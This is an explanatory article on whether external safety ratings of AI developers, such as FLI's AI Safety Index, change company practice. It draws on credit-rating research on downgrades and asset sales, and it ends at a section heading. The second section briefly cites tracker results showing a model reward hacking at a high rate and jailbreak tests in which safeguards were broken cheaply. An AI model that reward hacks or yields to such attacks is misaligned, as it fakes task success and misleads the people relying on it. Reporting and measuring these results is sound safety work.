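# Whether external safety ratings and downgrades change how AI developers work

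## Who rates AI developers on safety, and how a grade is made

An external safety rating is a grade or score of an AI developer's safety practices, given by an organization the developer does not control. The developers covered here train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nonprofits and university groups have published such ratings since 2023. Some now publish them regularly, so a company can be downgraded, which means it receives a lower grade than the same rater gave it before. Many people hope that a poor grade will push a company to work more safely, but it is hard to tell whether it does without knowing what goes into the grade.

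Safety ratings of companies are easy to confuse with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that measure a single model. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, and Google's results on it vary widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had a 62.8% rate of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task), compared with 0.8% for the best model. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text it processes. Neither result shows who at Google has the power to stop a release. FAR.AI, a research organisation, also tests models rather than companies. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards of two models held under attack, while those of Grok 4.5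 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

An auditor with inside access can examine a company more closely than a public rater can, by reading internal records, questioning staff and comparing the company's documents with what its people do. Public raters don't have this access, and few other outsiders do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

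A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. The borrower eventually repays or defaults, so after enough years anyone can compare the ratings with the defaults. Safety grades can't be checked this way because there is no agreed event to compare them with. Researchers have studied credit downgrades far more closely than safety downgrades, but anyone who applies their results to AI developers has to allow for the lack of such an event.

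### The raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. Its AI Safety Index is the broadest of the ratings and comes out about twice a year. FLI lists four editions, from November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The newest, which FLI calls Summer 2026, covers nine companies, none of which got higher than a C+.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, has a narrower scope. It rates safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. It looks at how a company finds risks, sets measurable thresholds for them and reduces them, and at who is responsible. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its second round came out on the same day as FLI's second edition, as Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME, so researchers can't separate the two ratings'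 effects on a company by timing alone.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the Foundation Model Transparency Index first in October 2023 and again in May 2024. The index measures disclosure, so a developer can score well by fully describing a mediocre practice.

Zach Stein-Perlman made AI Lab Watch alone, without funding or institutional backing. He listed what developers should do for safety and scored the leading companies against that list. When asked at the launch what the site was for, he said he had originally wanted it to attract attention, had realised some weeks earlier that it wouldn't, and had launched it largely to get feedback on whether to continue. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rebuilt version in 2025, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.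 He kept the numbers because he thought they were much better than nothing and knew of no better design. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would actually mean, which is a fair question for any of these raters. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025.

The raters also borrow from one another. FLI takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, and its own reviewers do only the scoring. For technical safety research, it still uses AI Lab Watch's tracking and adds newer work. So when FLI and SaferAI agree that a company's framework is weak, that is less evidence than two separate investigations would provide.

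### How FLI makes a grade

FLI's staff begin with indicators, the individual items on which a rater collects evidence, such as a whistleblowing policy or outside testing before release. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential Safety covers a company's preparations for future systems that match or exceed human abilities. FLI kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two under Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their models.

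FLI collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: the technical reports that companies release with their models, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results, interviews with executives and press reports. In April, FLI staff also e-mailed each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. FLI rewards companies for answering, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company returned the survey. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's press release for the winter edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency".

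The staff sort all this into grading sheets, by domain and company, and send them to seven reviewers, most of whom are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise, and gives each company one letter per domain. The sheets describe absolute standards for the letters, so in principle every company could pass or fail. The evidence within a domain has no fixed weights, so one reviewer may base the Risk Assessment grade on outside testing while another gives more weight to trials of whether a model helps people do harm.

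The rest is arithmetic. Letters become numbers on the American grade-point scale: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores:

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

where each D is the mean grade in one domain. The result becomes a letter again, apparently by rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, which starts at 2.3, although it lies much closer to the 2.7 of a B-.

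Each domain counts for a sixth of the score, so the four indicators on safety frameworks together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing. Because scores are rounded to letter grades, a tiny change in score can change the grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 in the summer edition that followed, which put it below the 2.3 cutoff and turned its C+ into a C. The scorecard in FLI's summer report lists the C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but a sentence in the FLI report's results chapter still lists a C+.

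If one of five reviewers lowered OpenAI from a C to a D in one of the six domains, its overall score would drop by 1/(5 × 6), or about 0.033, which is more than the 0.03 it lost. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether something like this happened. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, the governance researcher Robert Trager. OpenAI's downgrade is therefore too small to mean anything by itself. Larger falls, such as xAI's from 1.17 to 0.65, are harder to explain by one reviewer's grades, but they also need investigation before anyone attributes them to a change inside the company.

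### What the raters cannot see

The main weakness of FLI's method, which it acknowledges, is that companies decide what they disclose. FLI cannot verify their individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. A company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't publish the results will look much like one that hardly tests at all.

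Security, for example, is hard to grade from public information. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them would have the model. Future of Life Institute staff wanted to assess what companies spend on protecting weights, but companies rarely disclose it. The staff looked instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, which doesn't measure spending on protection. Readers told Stein-Perlman that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. He shared that impression but could not find a criterion based on public information that would capture it.

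Reviewers can also interpret a lack of information differently. Some of FLI's reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Both remarks are accurate but support different grades, and because the weights are discretionary, each reviewer decides alone which grade to give.

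FLI also says that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, and that its benchmarks and recorded incidents probably understate the real harm models do. But its dependence on disclosure matters most for judging whether companies change, because disclosure is the easiest thing for a company to change.

### From a changed grade to a changed company

A company's grade can rise from one edition to the next for several reasons. Its managers may have changed how the company works, or they may only have published a document about a years-old practice or filled in the survey this time. The company may have released a new flagship model that does better on the four benchmarks under Current Harms. FLI may also have changed the indicators, which numbered 42 in the first edition (according to *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* in Tom's Guide), 35 in Winter 2025 and 37 now. A grade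 can fall for similar reasons, or because a lawsuit or newspaper report reveals old conduct.

Of the eight companies graded in both of the latest editions, seven scored lower in the summer than in the winter. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. Those changes cannot fully explain the lower scores, because Meta was the only company whose score rose, and DeepSeek and xAI had the largest falls. The two new indicators or a stricter panel may also have contributed. Readers cannot determine the cause from the grades alone. They can learn more by comparing the evidence under the same indicator in two editions' grading sheets, which FLI publishes in full along with the survey answers.

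An organisational practice is something that governs what a company's staff do from day to day. The table lists the kinds that matter for safety, with FLI's coverage of each.

| Practice | Example of a real change | FLI indicators that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | The company builds up or disbands a safety team | None specifically, though the survey has questions on teams |
| Budgets | Safety staff get more or less money or computing power | None on internal spending |
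| Decision rights | An officer or board gains or loses the power to stop a release | Risk Governance; Company Structure and Mandate |
| Testing before release | Outside testers get earlier or fuller access to a model | The six Risk Assessment indicators |
| Reporting channels | Employees get an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation | The three whistleblowing indicators |
| Binding policies | A threshold obliges managers to hold back a model | The four Safety Frameworks indicators |

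The index offers least on staffing and budgets, which an outsider would most like to see. But a company can improve its results on several Information Sharing indicators through paperwork, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, filing a report under the G7's voluntary scheme, endorsing a public statement on superintelligence or returning FLI's survey. Some of these steps may lead to real work later. However, four companies with no safety framework of their own got some credit in that domain for signing commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

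A company's practices can fall short of its written policy. FLI's reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down because it was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other ways.

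## How a rating could change a company, in theory

A safety rater cannot order an AI developer to do anything, so a grade changes how the company works only if someone who sees it acts on it. That person might be a lender who charges more, an engineer who turns down a job, or a manager who reads the report and is persuaded by it. Economists who study credit ratings have explained the lender's role in the most detail.

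*The Real Effects of Ratings Actions* (Bongaerts and Schlingemann, 2022) distinguishes two ways a company might respond to a credit downgrade. Through the discipline channel, the downgrade pushes managers to fix a problem they had left alone. Through the financial constraints channel, it makes financing more expensive or harder to get, so the company acts to raise or save cash. People who hope that safety grades will improve AI companies are hoping for something like discipline. Financial pressure could also change a company, but it would not necessarily make it safer.

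### Discipline: the rating agency as a monitor

Bongaerts and Schlingemann are concerned with companies that keep a business they run badly and ought to sell. Managers may do this because they enjoy running a bigger company or don't want to admit a loss. *Credit ratings as coordination mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006) is about a different fault, excessive risk, but it explains how an outside agency could make managers correct a fault.

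One explanation of how ratings change companies focuses on the credit watch, an agency's announcement that it is reviewing a rating. When the agency notices a change that might weaken a borrower, it asks the managers what they will do about it. They promise specific actions, often with targets and deadlines, and the rating stays on watch while they carry them out. The agency may confirm the rating if they keep the promise, or downgrade the company if they don't. Agencies also set terms after a downgrade. When Moody's downgraded the telecoms companies KPN and France Telecom in 2000, it gave them 12 to 18 months to bring their debt into line with the new ratings.

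The agency can't enforce such a deal itself. Its power comes from investors, many of whom follow ratings because rules require them to. Pension funds can often buy only highly rated bonds, and American regulations have kept some financial institutions from buying low-rated ones since 1936. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot and Milbourn, 2002), an earlier version of the paper, uses a small model to show why these investors matter. The example below follows the structure of that model but uses invented numbers.

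A sound company borrows 100. It can choose a safe project, which returns 180 for certain, or a risky one, which has a 60% chance of returning 200 and otherwise returns nothing. Lenders can't see which project it chooses. They know that one borrower in five is a poor company with only the risky project, but they can't tell which borrowers are poor companies.

- If lenders expect sound companies to play safe, they break even by asking for 100 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 109. The company then keeps 71 from the safe project, against an expected 55 from the risky one, so it plays safe.
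- If lenders expect sound companies to gamble, they ask for 100 / 0.6, or about 167. The company would keep only 13 from the safe project, against an expected 20 from the risky one, so it gambles.

Lenders' expectations about whether the company will play safe are self-fulfilling, so a rating can determine the outcome if enough lenders follow it. In this example, the company plays safe whenever its average repayment is below 150. That happens once lenders who follow a good rating provide more than about 29% of the money, and the other lenders can then rely on the company to play safe too. If the share is smaller, the rating doesn't determine the outcome.

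If this theory is right, much of a rating's effect comes before any downgrade, while the company is on watch. The downgrade itself would show investors that the company didn't do what it had agreed to, which would explain why share prices fall after downgrades but barely react to upgrades. But when Chan, Faff and colleagues (2011) tested this directly, using Moody's ratings of American companies from 1990 to 2006, they found no compelling evidence that watch procedures work this way. Boot and Milbourn also concede that the arrangement may not hold for a company that needs no new funding and whose existing debt won't soon change in price.

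### Financial constraints: the rating that alters what it measures

A downgrade can hurt a company even if its managers have nothing to correct. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) gives three reasons why a downgrade makes borrowing more expensive: investors think worse of the company, regulations stop some of them from holding its bonds, and its contracts may contain rating triggers, which are clauses that take effect when the rating falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported having such triggers.

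Higher interest makes default more likely, which justifies a lower rating. In Manso's model, the same company can therefore have either a generous rating, low interest and a low risk of default, or a harsh rating, high interest and a high risk of default. The rating is accurate in either case. A small piece of bad news can cause a downgrade of several grades or immediate default, which Manso calls a "credit-cliff dynamic". In his main numerical example, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the value of the company's assets under the harsh rating and almost nothing under the generous one.

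Generous ratings can also do harm. Goldstein and Huang (2020), in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, model a similar loop in which creditors respond to the rating, the company changes its investments in response to the creditors, and its credit quality changes as a result. The agency in their model inflates its ratings, so more companies obtain high ones. Some of these companies "gamble for resurrection", taking long-shot risks in the hope of escaping failure.

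A safety grade with financial consequences could backfire in a similar way. An AI developer that got a poor grade because its safety team was weak might cut that team if it then needed to save cash.

### Telling the two channels apart

Bongaerts and Schlingemann put both channels into one model, in *Internet Appendix for The real effects of ratings actions* (2022). A chief executive runs a core business and a less profitable side business, which she likes owning for its own sake. Before any downgrade, she keeps the side business as long as

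r ≤ IRR + β

where r is the company's cost of capital, IRR is the rate of return on the side business, and β is the value she personally gets from owning it, expressed as a rate on the same capital. Suppose that capital costs 8%, the side business returns 7%, and her enjoyment is worth 2%. She keeps it, although shareholders would be better off without it.

Then the company's rating falls, and selling the side business would restore it. Keeping the business is worth one percentage point to her (7 + 2 − 8), but only on the capital invested there. If the business uses a fifth of the company's capital, the benefit equals 0.2 points across the whole company. The downgrade raises the cost of all the company's capital, so she will sell if that increase is more than 0.2 points. If it is less, she keeps the side business and sells other assets to reduce debt instead.

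In the model, a downgrade makes asset sales more likely whether it works through discipline or financial constraints. If it works through discipline, companies are more likely to sell side businesses and those that perform poorly. If companies report their purposes truthfully, they should mostly cite restructuring as the reason for the sales when discipline dominates, and debt reduction when financial constraints do.

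To tell whether a downgrade disciplined a company, researchers have to look at what the company changed and why, because companies can also act after a downgrade for other reasons. Spinoffs help separate the explanations. A company usually receives no cash for spinning off a business, so a spinoff makes sense as a correction but not as a way to raise money. When Bongaerts and Schlingemann tested the predictions on American companies, they found support only for financial constraints. The channels can also operate together, as when a company sells a failing business and repays debt with the proceeds, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other. Some managers will do nothing, because change costs too much or they are too attached to the business to give it up.

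### Routes that need no lender

A grade that has no effect on borrowing can still matter. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015), a study of environmental ratings and pollution in the United States, describes several ways it might.

The most familiar way a rating could change a company is through its reputation. After a poor rating, customers may go elsewhere, and even investors who don't care about the environment may expect clean-up bills or protests. Managers may also be ashamed of an F. Employees read ratings too, and a company that recruits from a small pool of specialists has reason to worry about their opinion.

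Ratings put more pressure on a company when they cover most of its industry, because they are harder to ignore and customers who want to avoid a poorly rated company have more alternatives. Managers may also learn from published ratings, which identify high scorers whose practices they can copy and help establish which practices the industry regards as normal. Some improvements need attention more than money. For example, one electrical equipment firm reduced its copper emissions by lowering its margin of error in cutting wire from 10% to 7%.

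If these routes work, they should leave different traces.

| Route | What an observer should see |
|---|---|
| Reputation and shame | Managers fix the faults that outsiders can see, and respond most when the press covers the grade |
| Staff and recruits | Companies that compete hardest for the same specialists change most, especially on matters those specialists care about |
| Comparison with rivals | Companies respond more as the rater covers more of their competitors |
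| Learning | Companies copy particular practices from high scorers, even after a grade that drew little attention |

Sharkey and Bromley expect companies to respond less to a rating when its audience doesn't care about what the rater measures or can't penalise a company for a poor result.

### How ratings misfire

People often change their behaviour because someone is measuring them, which sociologists call reactivity. A rating depends on reactivity to do any good, but reactivity can also lead people to raise their score without improving what it is meant to measure.

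University rankings are the classic example of ratings changing the organisations they rate. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes how most educators dislike the rankings and their methods but can't ignore the effect on applicants, alumni and employers. A change in rank can bring champagne and bonuses, or emergency meetings and fears for jobs. American law schools at first denounced the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. According to Sharkey and Bromley's summary of Sauder and Espeland's interviews, the schools then turned to activities that would raise their rank, even where the benefit to students was less clear. An AI developer could likewise tune its models to the few benchmarks that a rater uses.

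A company can also respond without changing its work at all. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many organizations adopt formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival by doing so. What their staff do may have little to do with those structures, a gap known as decoupling. Meta looks like an example, because it has a reasonable whistleblowing policy but has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

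The two failures leave different evidence. A law school that chases its rank spends its time and money differently, so its records will show a change, though perhaps a useless one. A decoupled company's records will show a new policy but otherwise look the same as before.

### The threat of a grade

All the routes described so far can begin before a rater publishes anything. A company may act because it fears a poor grade, which is mainly how the credit watch works. Unrated companies may act too. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that managers who expect to be rated eventually will start reducing pollution early, and they cite similar behaviour elsewhere. Some non-union employers improved pay and conditions to keep unions out. Fines on a few water polluters led to a disproportionate fall in pollution across the state, because other firms concluded that the regulator was strict.

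The effect of a threatened downgrade is hard to study because, if the threat works, the company improves and is not downgraded. Downgraded companies are therefore disproportionately those on which the threat failed. And if a rating makes every company in an industry more careful, comparing downgraded companies with the rest will miss that effect, because both groups have changed. Bongaerts and Schlingemann deliberately leave anticipation out of their study because they lack a method that could detect it. A rating could therefore have had a large effect even if a study finds that companies did little after a downgrade.

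### Other explanations for reform after a downgrade

The opposite error is to credit the rating with changes that would have happened anyway, most obviously by overlooking a common cause. A fall in demand for a company's products may lead an agency to downgrade it and the company to sell a division. Similarly, a newspaper report about silenced employees could lower an AI developer's governance grade and separately lead its board to rewrite the employment contracts.

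Even if the same problem leads to both a downgrade and a change at the company, the downgrade may contribute to the change. In Bongaerts and Schlingemann's model, a downgrade makes sales more likely, beyond the effect of the deterioration that prompted it. This added effect is hard to measure, but researchers can compare similar companies on either side of a rating boundary, where the same bad news downgrades one and not the other. OpenAI's narrow fall to a C is the kind of downgrade this comparison needs. But FLI grades only nine companies, so researchers will rarely find a similar company that narrowly avoided the same downgrade.

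Regression to the mean is easier to overlook. An unusually bad measurement tends to be followed by a better one, even if the thing being measured hasn't changed. Suppose nine companies have identical, unchanging safety practices that deserve a 2.0, or a C. Luck in the choice of reviewers and the timing of news moves each score by −0.3, 0 or +0.3, with equal probability. In a typical edition, three companies get 1.7 (a C−), three get 2.0 and three get 2.3 (a C+). In the next edition, luck moves the scores again, independently of the first time. The three companies that had a C− now score 2.0 on average, an apparent improvement of 0.3, and those that had a C+ fall by the same amount on average. Any company with a C− has a two-in-three chance of a higher grade next time and no chance of a lower one. A rater who looked only at the worst performers would wrongly conclude that their bad grades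 had led them to improve.

Measuring the outcome separately from the grade reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. If a company earned its low grade in a year with an unusually high number of incidents, both the incident count and the grade will probably move back toward their usual levels the next year.

Finally, the rater may have changed its method. In April 1982 Moody's divided its broad categories into finer ones, so a company rated A became an A1, A2 or A3 although nothing about the company had changed. This would mislead anyone who read the new labels as news about the companies, but it gave researchers a rare chance to observe the effect of a rating alone. Kliger and Sarig, whose study Boot and Milbourn discuss, found that the change had no significant effect on the total value of the firms, but that a better label raised the value of a firm's debt and lowered that of its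 shares. FLI's two new indicators don't allow the same test, because FLI collected new evidence on all the other indicators at the same time. FLI could separate the effect of the new indicators from that of the new evidence by also publishing each company's score on the old indicators alone.

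## Credit downgrades and asset sales: the main study

Moody's relabelling of 1982 was a clean test of what a rating does by itself, but such accidents are rare, and Bongaerts and Schlingemann didn't have one to study. They used 26 years of American data to examine whether and why downgrades cause companies to restructure, and tried to rule out other explanations one at a time. They conclude in a 2024 article in *Management Science* that downgrades do lead companies to sell assets, and that the companies are trying to ease their finances. They found no evidence that companies were correcting a poor choice of businesses. They make a good case that downgrades cause sales, but their case about the motive is weaker than the abstract suggests, because most sellers gave no usable reason and several of the tests are too imprecise to tell the two motives apart.

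Bongaerts and Schlingemann released the full results in a July 2022 working paper. The online appendix to their journal article has the same date and the same estimates, including those relating watchlists to each kind of sale. The abstracts of the article and the working paper give the same conclusions in almost the same words.

### The companies and their sales

The sample starts with every company listed in the United States between 1990 and 2015. Bongaerts and Schlingemann removed financial firms, regulated utilities and companies with less than $75 million in assets at 1990 prices, which left 8,980. Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated 3,253 of these at some point, and 58% of the rated companies had at least one downgrade. Data on the unrated companies help to estimate how size, debt and profits affect asset sales, but not the effect of a downgrade.

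The two economists used a commercial database of deals to find completed sales worth at least $10 million at 1990 prices, and matched 4,974 of them to 1,657 companies in the sample. The median sale was worth $92 million, and half of the sales came to less than 2.7% of the seller's assets.

Asset sales are more useful to study here than investment spending, because a cut in investment doesn't reveal whether a company owns the right businesses. An asset sale happens on a specific date and is hard to reverse, and researchers can look at what the company sold.

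In the raw data, 14.4% of companies making a sale had been downgraded within the past year, compared with 4.8% of all companies in an average month. This threefold difference exaggerates the effect of downgrades. Only rated companies can be downgraded, and they tend to be large and have more to sell. Companies in trouble are also more likely both to be downgraded and to sell assets.

### How the model gets to 45%

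To make a fairer comparison, Bongaerts and Schlingemann used a hazard model, a statistical tool for studying how long it takes until something happens. In this case the event is a company's next asset sale. Every company has some chance of making a sale in a given month, and the model estimates how that chance differs between companies. In simplified form:

rate of sales = baseline × exp(0.369 × D + other factors)

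D is 1 if S&P downgraded the company within the past 12 months and 0 otherwise. The baseline depends only on how long the company has gone without a sale, so it is the same for two companies that have waited equally long. If they also match on every other factor, the ratio of their rates of sales depends only on D. The downgraded company's rate is then exp(0.369), or about 1.45, times the other's, which is the 45% increase. The margin of error for that increase runs from about 28% to 64%. The coefficient for an upgrade is −0.183, which means about 17% fewer sales.

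The effect is moderate in absolute terms. Based on the study's counts, rated companies made roughly 14 asset sales a year per 100 companies, so a 45% increase would add about six.

The other factors include a company's current rating, size, debt, cash, profits, growth and investment, along with its industry, the period, and how easily other firms could use its assets. The estimated increase was 82% when the model contained only the rating variables, 48% once Bongaerts and Schlingemann added the companies' finances, and 45% once they also added industry and period. Unknown differences between companies might also account for some of the increase, so they spent much of the paper on further checks.

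### Ruling out a common cause

Researchers can separate the effect of a downgrade from the effect of the bad news behind it only because ratings don't follow creditworthiness perfectly. The economists Kempf and Tsoutsoura had found that analysts downgrade companies more often when the president is from the party they oppose. Because their data are confidential, they reran the analysis on Bongaerts and Schlingemann's sample. They compared analysts who rated the same company in the same quarter, and those who opposed the president's party were 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more likely to downgrade it. The company's condition can't explain that gap, because all the analysts were rating the same company at the same time.

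So some downgrades depend partly on who happens to do the rating. An ideal study would use only those downgrades, but Bongaerts and Schlingemann also included others, so their 45% includes many downgrades that companies fully deserved. The noise in the ratings still gives them similar companies with different ratings, which they need for every comparison that follows.

Several of their checks target a particular rival explanation.

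| Rival explanation | What they did | Increase in sales after a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| A bad year for the whole industry | Compared companies within the same industry and year | 43% |
| Trouble that a bank had already noticed | Added breaches of loan conditions (data to 2011) | 45% |
| Default risk that shareholders had already noticed | Added Moody's default estimates, which use share prices | 37% |
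| Default risk that bondholders had already noticed | Added credit spreads (data from July 2002) | 28% |
| The aftermath of a takeover | Looked only at companies with no recent acquisition | 37% |
| Private information passed to the agency | Looked only at the period from September 2010, when a rule change stopped companies from giving agencies material information in confidence | 36% |

The bank, shareholder and bondholder checks all use the reactions of people with money at stake as a proxy for problems that researchers can't observe. No list of controls is complete, but if a company has a hidden problem, these people have probably noticed it.

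Loan covenants are conditions that a borrower accepts in a loan contract, often limits on its debt. Companies that had breached one in the past year sold assets at a rate about 80% higher, a much bigger difference than for a downgrade. But adding these breaches to the model hardly changed the estimate for downgrades, which was 47% without them in the same years, so downgrades seem to have an effect of their own. Bongaerts and Schlingemann conclude that rating actions are poor substitutes for the monitoring that follows a covenant breach. A safety rater has no contract with the company either, and unlike a credit rater, it may have little influence over how much it costs the company to raise money.

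A credit spread is the extra interest that a company's bonds pay over government bonds. The 28% in the table is well below 45% mainly because the effect was smaller in the years since July 2002. The estimate for that period was already 29% without the spreads. Neither the spreads nor Moody's default estimates had a detectable relationship with asset sales once the other factors were in the model. That is reassuring if those other factors already captured default risk, but less so if market prices are a poor guide to whatever makes a company sell a division.

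Bongaerts and Schlingemann also matched downgraded companies with others in the same industry and month that had no downgrade and were as close as possible in rating, finances and default risk. The gap in asset sales between the two groups stayed flat in the six months before a downgrade and kept growing afterwards. Matching doesn't assume a particular mathematical relationship between debt or size and asset sales, so an error in the hazard model's formula can't explain the result.

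If ratings are responsible, downgrades should also matter most near the line between investment grade and high yield, where a rating most affects a company's cost of capital. Giving more weight to companies near that line raised the estimate, but only to between 48% and 51%.

### The placebo test

The cleverest check relies on rating agencies being slow. They try to look past the business cycle and are reluctant to change a rating, so much of the bad news behind a downgrade is public long before the downgrade. Companies can usually arrange an asset sale in a few months to a year, so if the bad news itself were causing the sales, many of them should come before the downgrade.

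Bongaerts and Schlingemann reran their model as if every downgrade had happened a year earlier. The coefficient dropped from 0.369 to 0.008, which means the estimated increase in sales fell from about 45% to about 1%. The margin of error around the 1% runs from roughly 13% fewer sales to 16% more, which rules out an effect close to 45%. They then put the real and the pretend downgrades into the same model. Sales were 45% higher in the year after a real downgrade and 3% lower in the year before it, and the 3% difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

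A year might be too long a shift, or some sales might take longer to arrange than expected. With a half-year shift, the increase was 40% after the real downgrade and 5% after the placebo downgrade. For smaller sales, which companies can arrange faster, the increases were 30% and 8%. Neither placebo increase is statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence against slow, public bad news as the cause, but weaker evidence against sudden news. Suppose a company loses its biggest customer in March, S&P downgrades it in April, and it sells a factory in September. The sale comes after the downgrade whether or not the downgrade contributed to it.

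The placebo group may also be unrepresentative, because it includes only companies that were later downgraded. A company that responded to bad news with a quick sale may have avoided a downgrade and so never entered the group. The sales rate in the year before a downgrade would then understate how often bad news alone leads companies to sell, making the test result look too favourable.

Bongaerts and Schlingemann accept that each check has weaknesses, but argue that it is much harder to explain them all away together. That seems right, because a rival explanation would need a cause that doesn't show up in the accounts, loan contracts or market prices, occurs at about the time of the downgrade, and makes companies sell assets. Such causes exist, but they would have to be common to produce most of a 45% increase.

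### Companies on watch

Managers may act while their company is still on watch, so Bongaerts and Schlingemann also added S&P's negative watchlists to the model. A company that had gone on negative watch in the past year sold assets at a 39% higher rate, and a downgrade raised that rate by a further 31%. Because the effects multiply, a company with both would have a rate about 82% higher than a similar company with neither.

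The watchlist data are less complete than the ratings. They came from a source with different company identifiers, so Bongaerts and Schlingemann had to match companies by name and kept only the matches they were sure of. Some companies that were on watch will therefore count as not on watch, which probably makes the 39% figure a little too low.

Watchlists are also the closest the study comes to measuring the effect of a threatened downgrade. If managers feared a downgrade and sold a division before the agency announced anything, the study counts that sale in the comparison group.

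### The reasons companies gave

The deals database records the seller's purpose for some sales. Bongaerts and Schlingemann classed a sale as financial if the company wanted to raise cash or pay down debt, and as disciplinary if the company wanted to concentrate on its core business or if the unit it sold was loss-making or bankrupt. They then estimated the effect of a downgrade on each kind of sale, once using every sale and once using only each company's first sale.

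| Stated purpose | Sales in the sample | Change after a downgrade, all sales | Change after a downgrade, first sales only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 247 | +75% | +138% |
| Disciplinary | 431 | +54% | −11% (not significant) |
| None that could be classified | About 4,300 | +46% | +55% |

Counting spin-offs as another form of restructuring raised the second analysis's figure from 138% to 156%, which is the upper end of the paper's range of 75% to 156%.

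When they counted every sale, disciplinary sales also rose by a statistically significant amount, and the difference between 75% and 54% is well within sampling error. The preference for financial sales appears clearly only among first sales, and even there the evidence is weak. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap between 138% and −11% falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The margin of error around the 156% runs from about 15% to more than 470%. Only 247 sales in the whole sample had a stated financial purpose, and fewer still were a company's first.

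The bigger problem is that 86% of sales have no classifiable purpose. These sales also became more common after downgrades, and there are so many of them that they make up most of the overall 45% increase. The study's conclusion about motive would be wrong if most of these sellers were quietly getting rid of businesses they ran badly, but stronger than it appears from the table if most of them needed cash.

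Managers may also misreport their reasons. A chief executive who ran a division badly would rather blame tight credit than admit it. Bongaerts and Schlingemann tried to reduce this bias by looking at young and recently appointed chief executives, who are less likely to have bought or mismanaged the business they are selling. If chief executives were disguising disciplinary sales, more of these sales should appear in these two groups. The estimated increases in disciplinary sales were smaller than for companies in general, at 15% and 43%, and neither was statistically significant. But the increases in financial sales weren't significant at the 5% level either, so the samples were probably too small to settle much.

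A comparison of ratings is more convincing. Among companies that had a negative rating action, those that gave a financial reason for selling were rated three notches (steps on the rating scale) lower, on average, than those that gave a disciplinary reason. The companies that claimed to need money were therefore in worse financial shape.

Negative watches produced a similar pattern. Bongaerts and Schlingemann found no link between watches and disciplinary sales when they looked at first sales. When they counted every sale, in the appendix, a negative watch was associated with 118% more financial sales and 53% more disciplinary ones. Their introduction reports only that they found no link between watchlists and disciplinary sales. The 53% figure is weak evidence because it is only just significant at the 5% level, but the theory predicts discipline most strongly at the watch stage.

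### Spin-offs and dividends

Spin-offs bring in no cash, so a rise in them after downgrades would have been evidence of discipline. Bongaerts and Schlingemann estimated a 21% increase after a downgrade, which they couldn't distinguish from no change. Because the sample contains only 268 spin-offs, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 30% to a doubling. They also concede that a flat number of spin-offs can't disprove discipline, because a manager can correct a mistake by selling the business instead.

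Payouts to shareholders are a more direct sign of financial pressure. Bongaerts and Schlingemann looked at whether companies cut their payouts (dividends plus share buybacks) by more than 5% from one year to the next. A downgrade made such a cut 5.8 percentage points more likely in the same year, and a downgrade in the previous year made it 4.5 points more likely. These estimates are precise and cover more than 5,000 companies, so they leave little doubt that companies save cash after a downgrade. They aren't evidence against discipline, however, since financial pressure and discipline can operate at once.

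### Which businesses the companies sold

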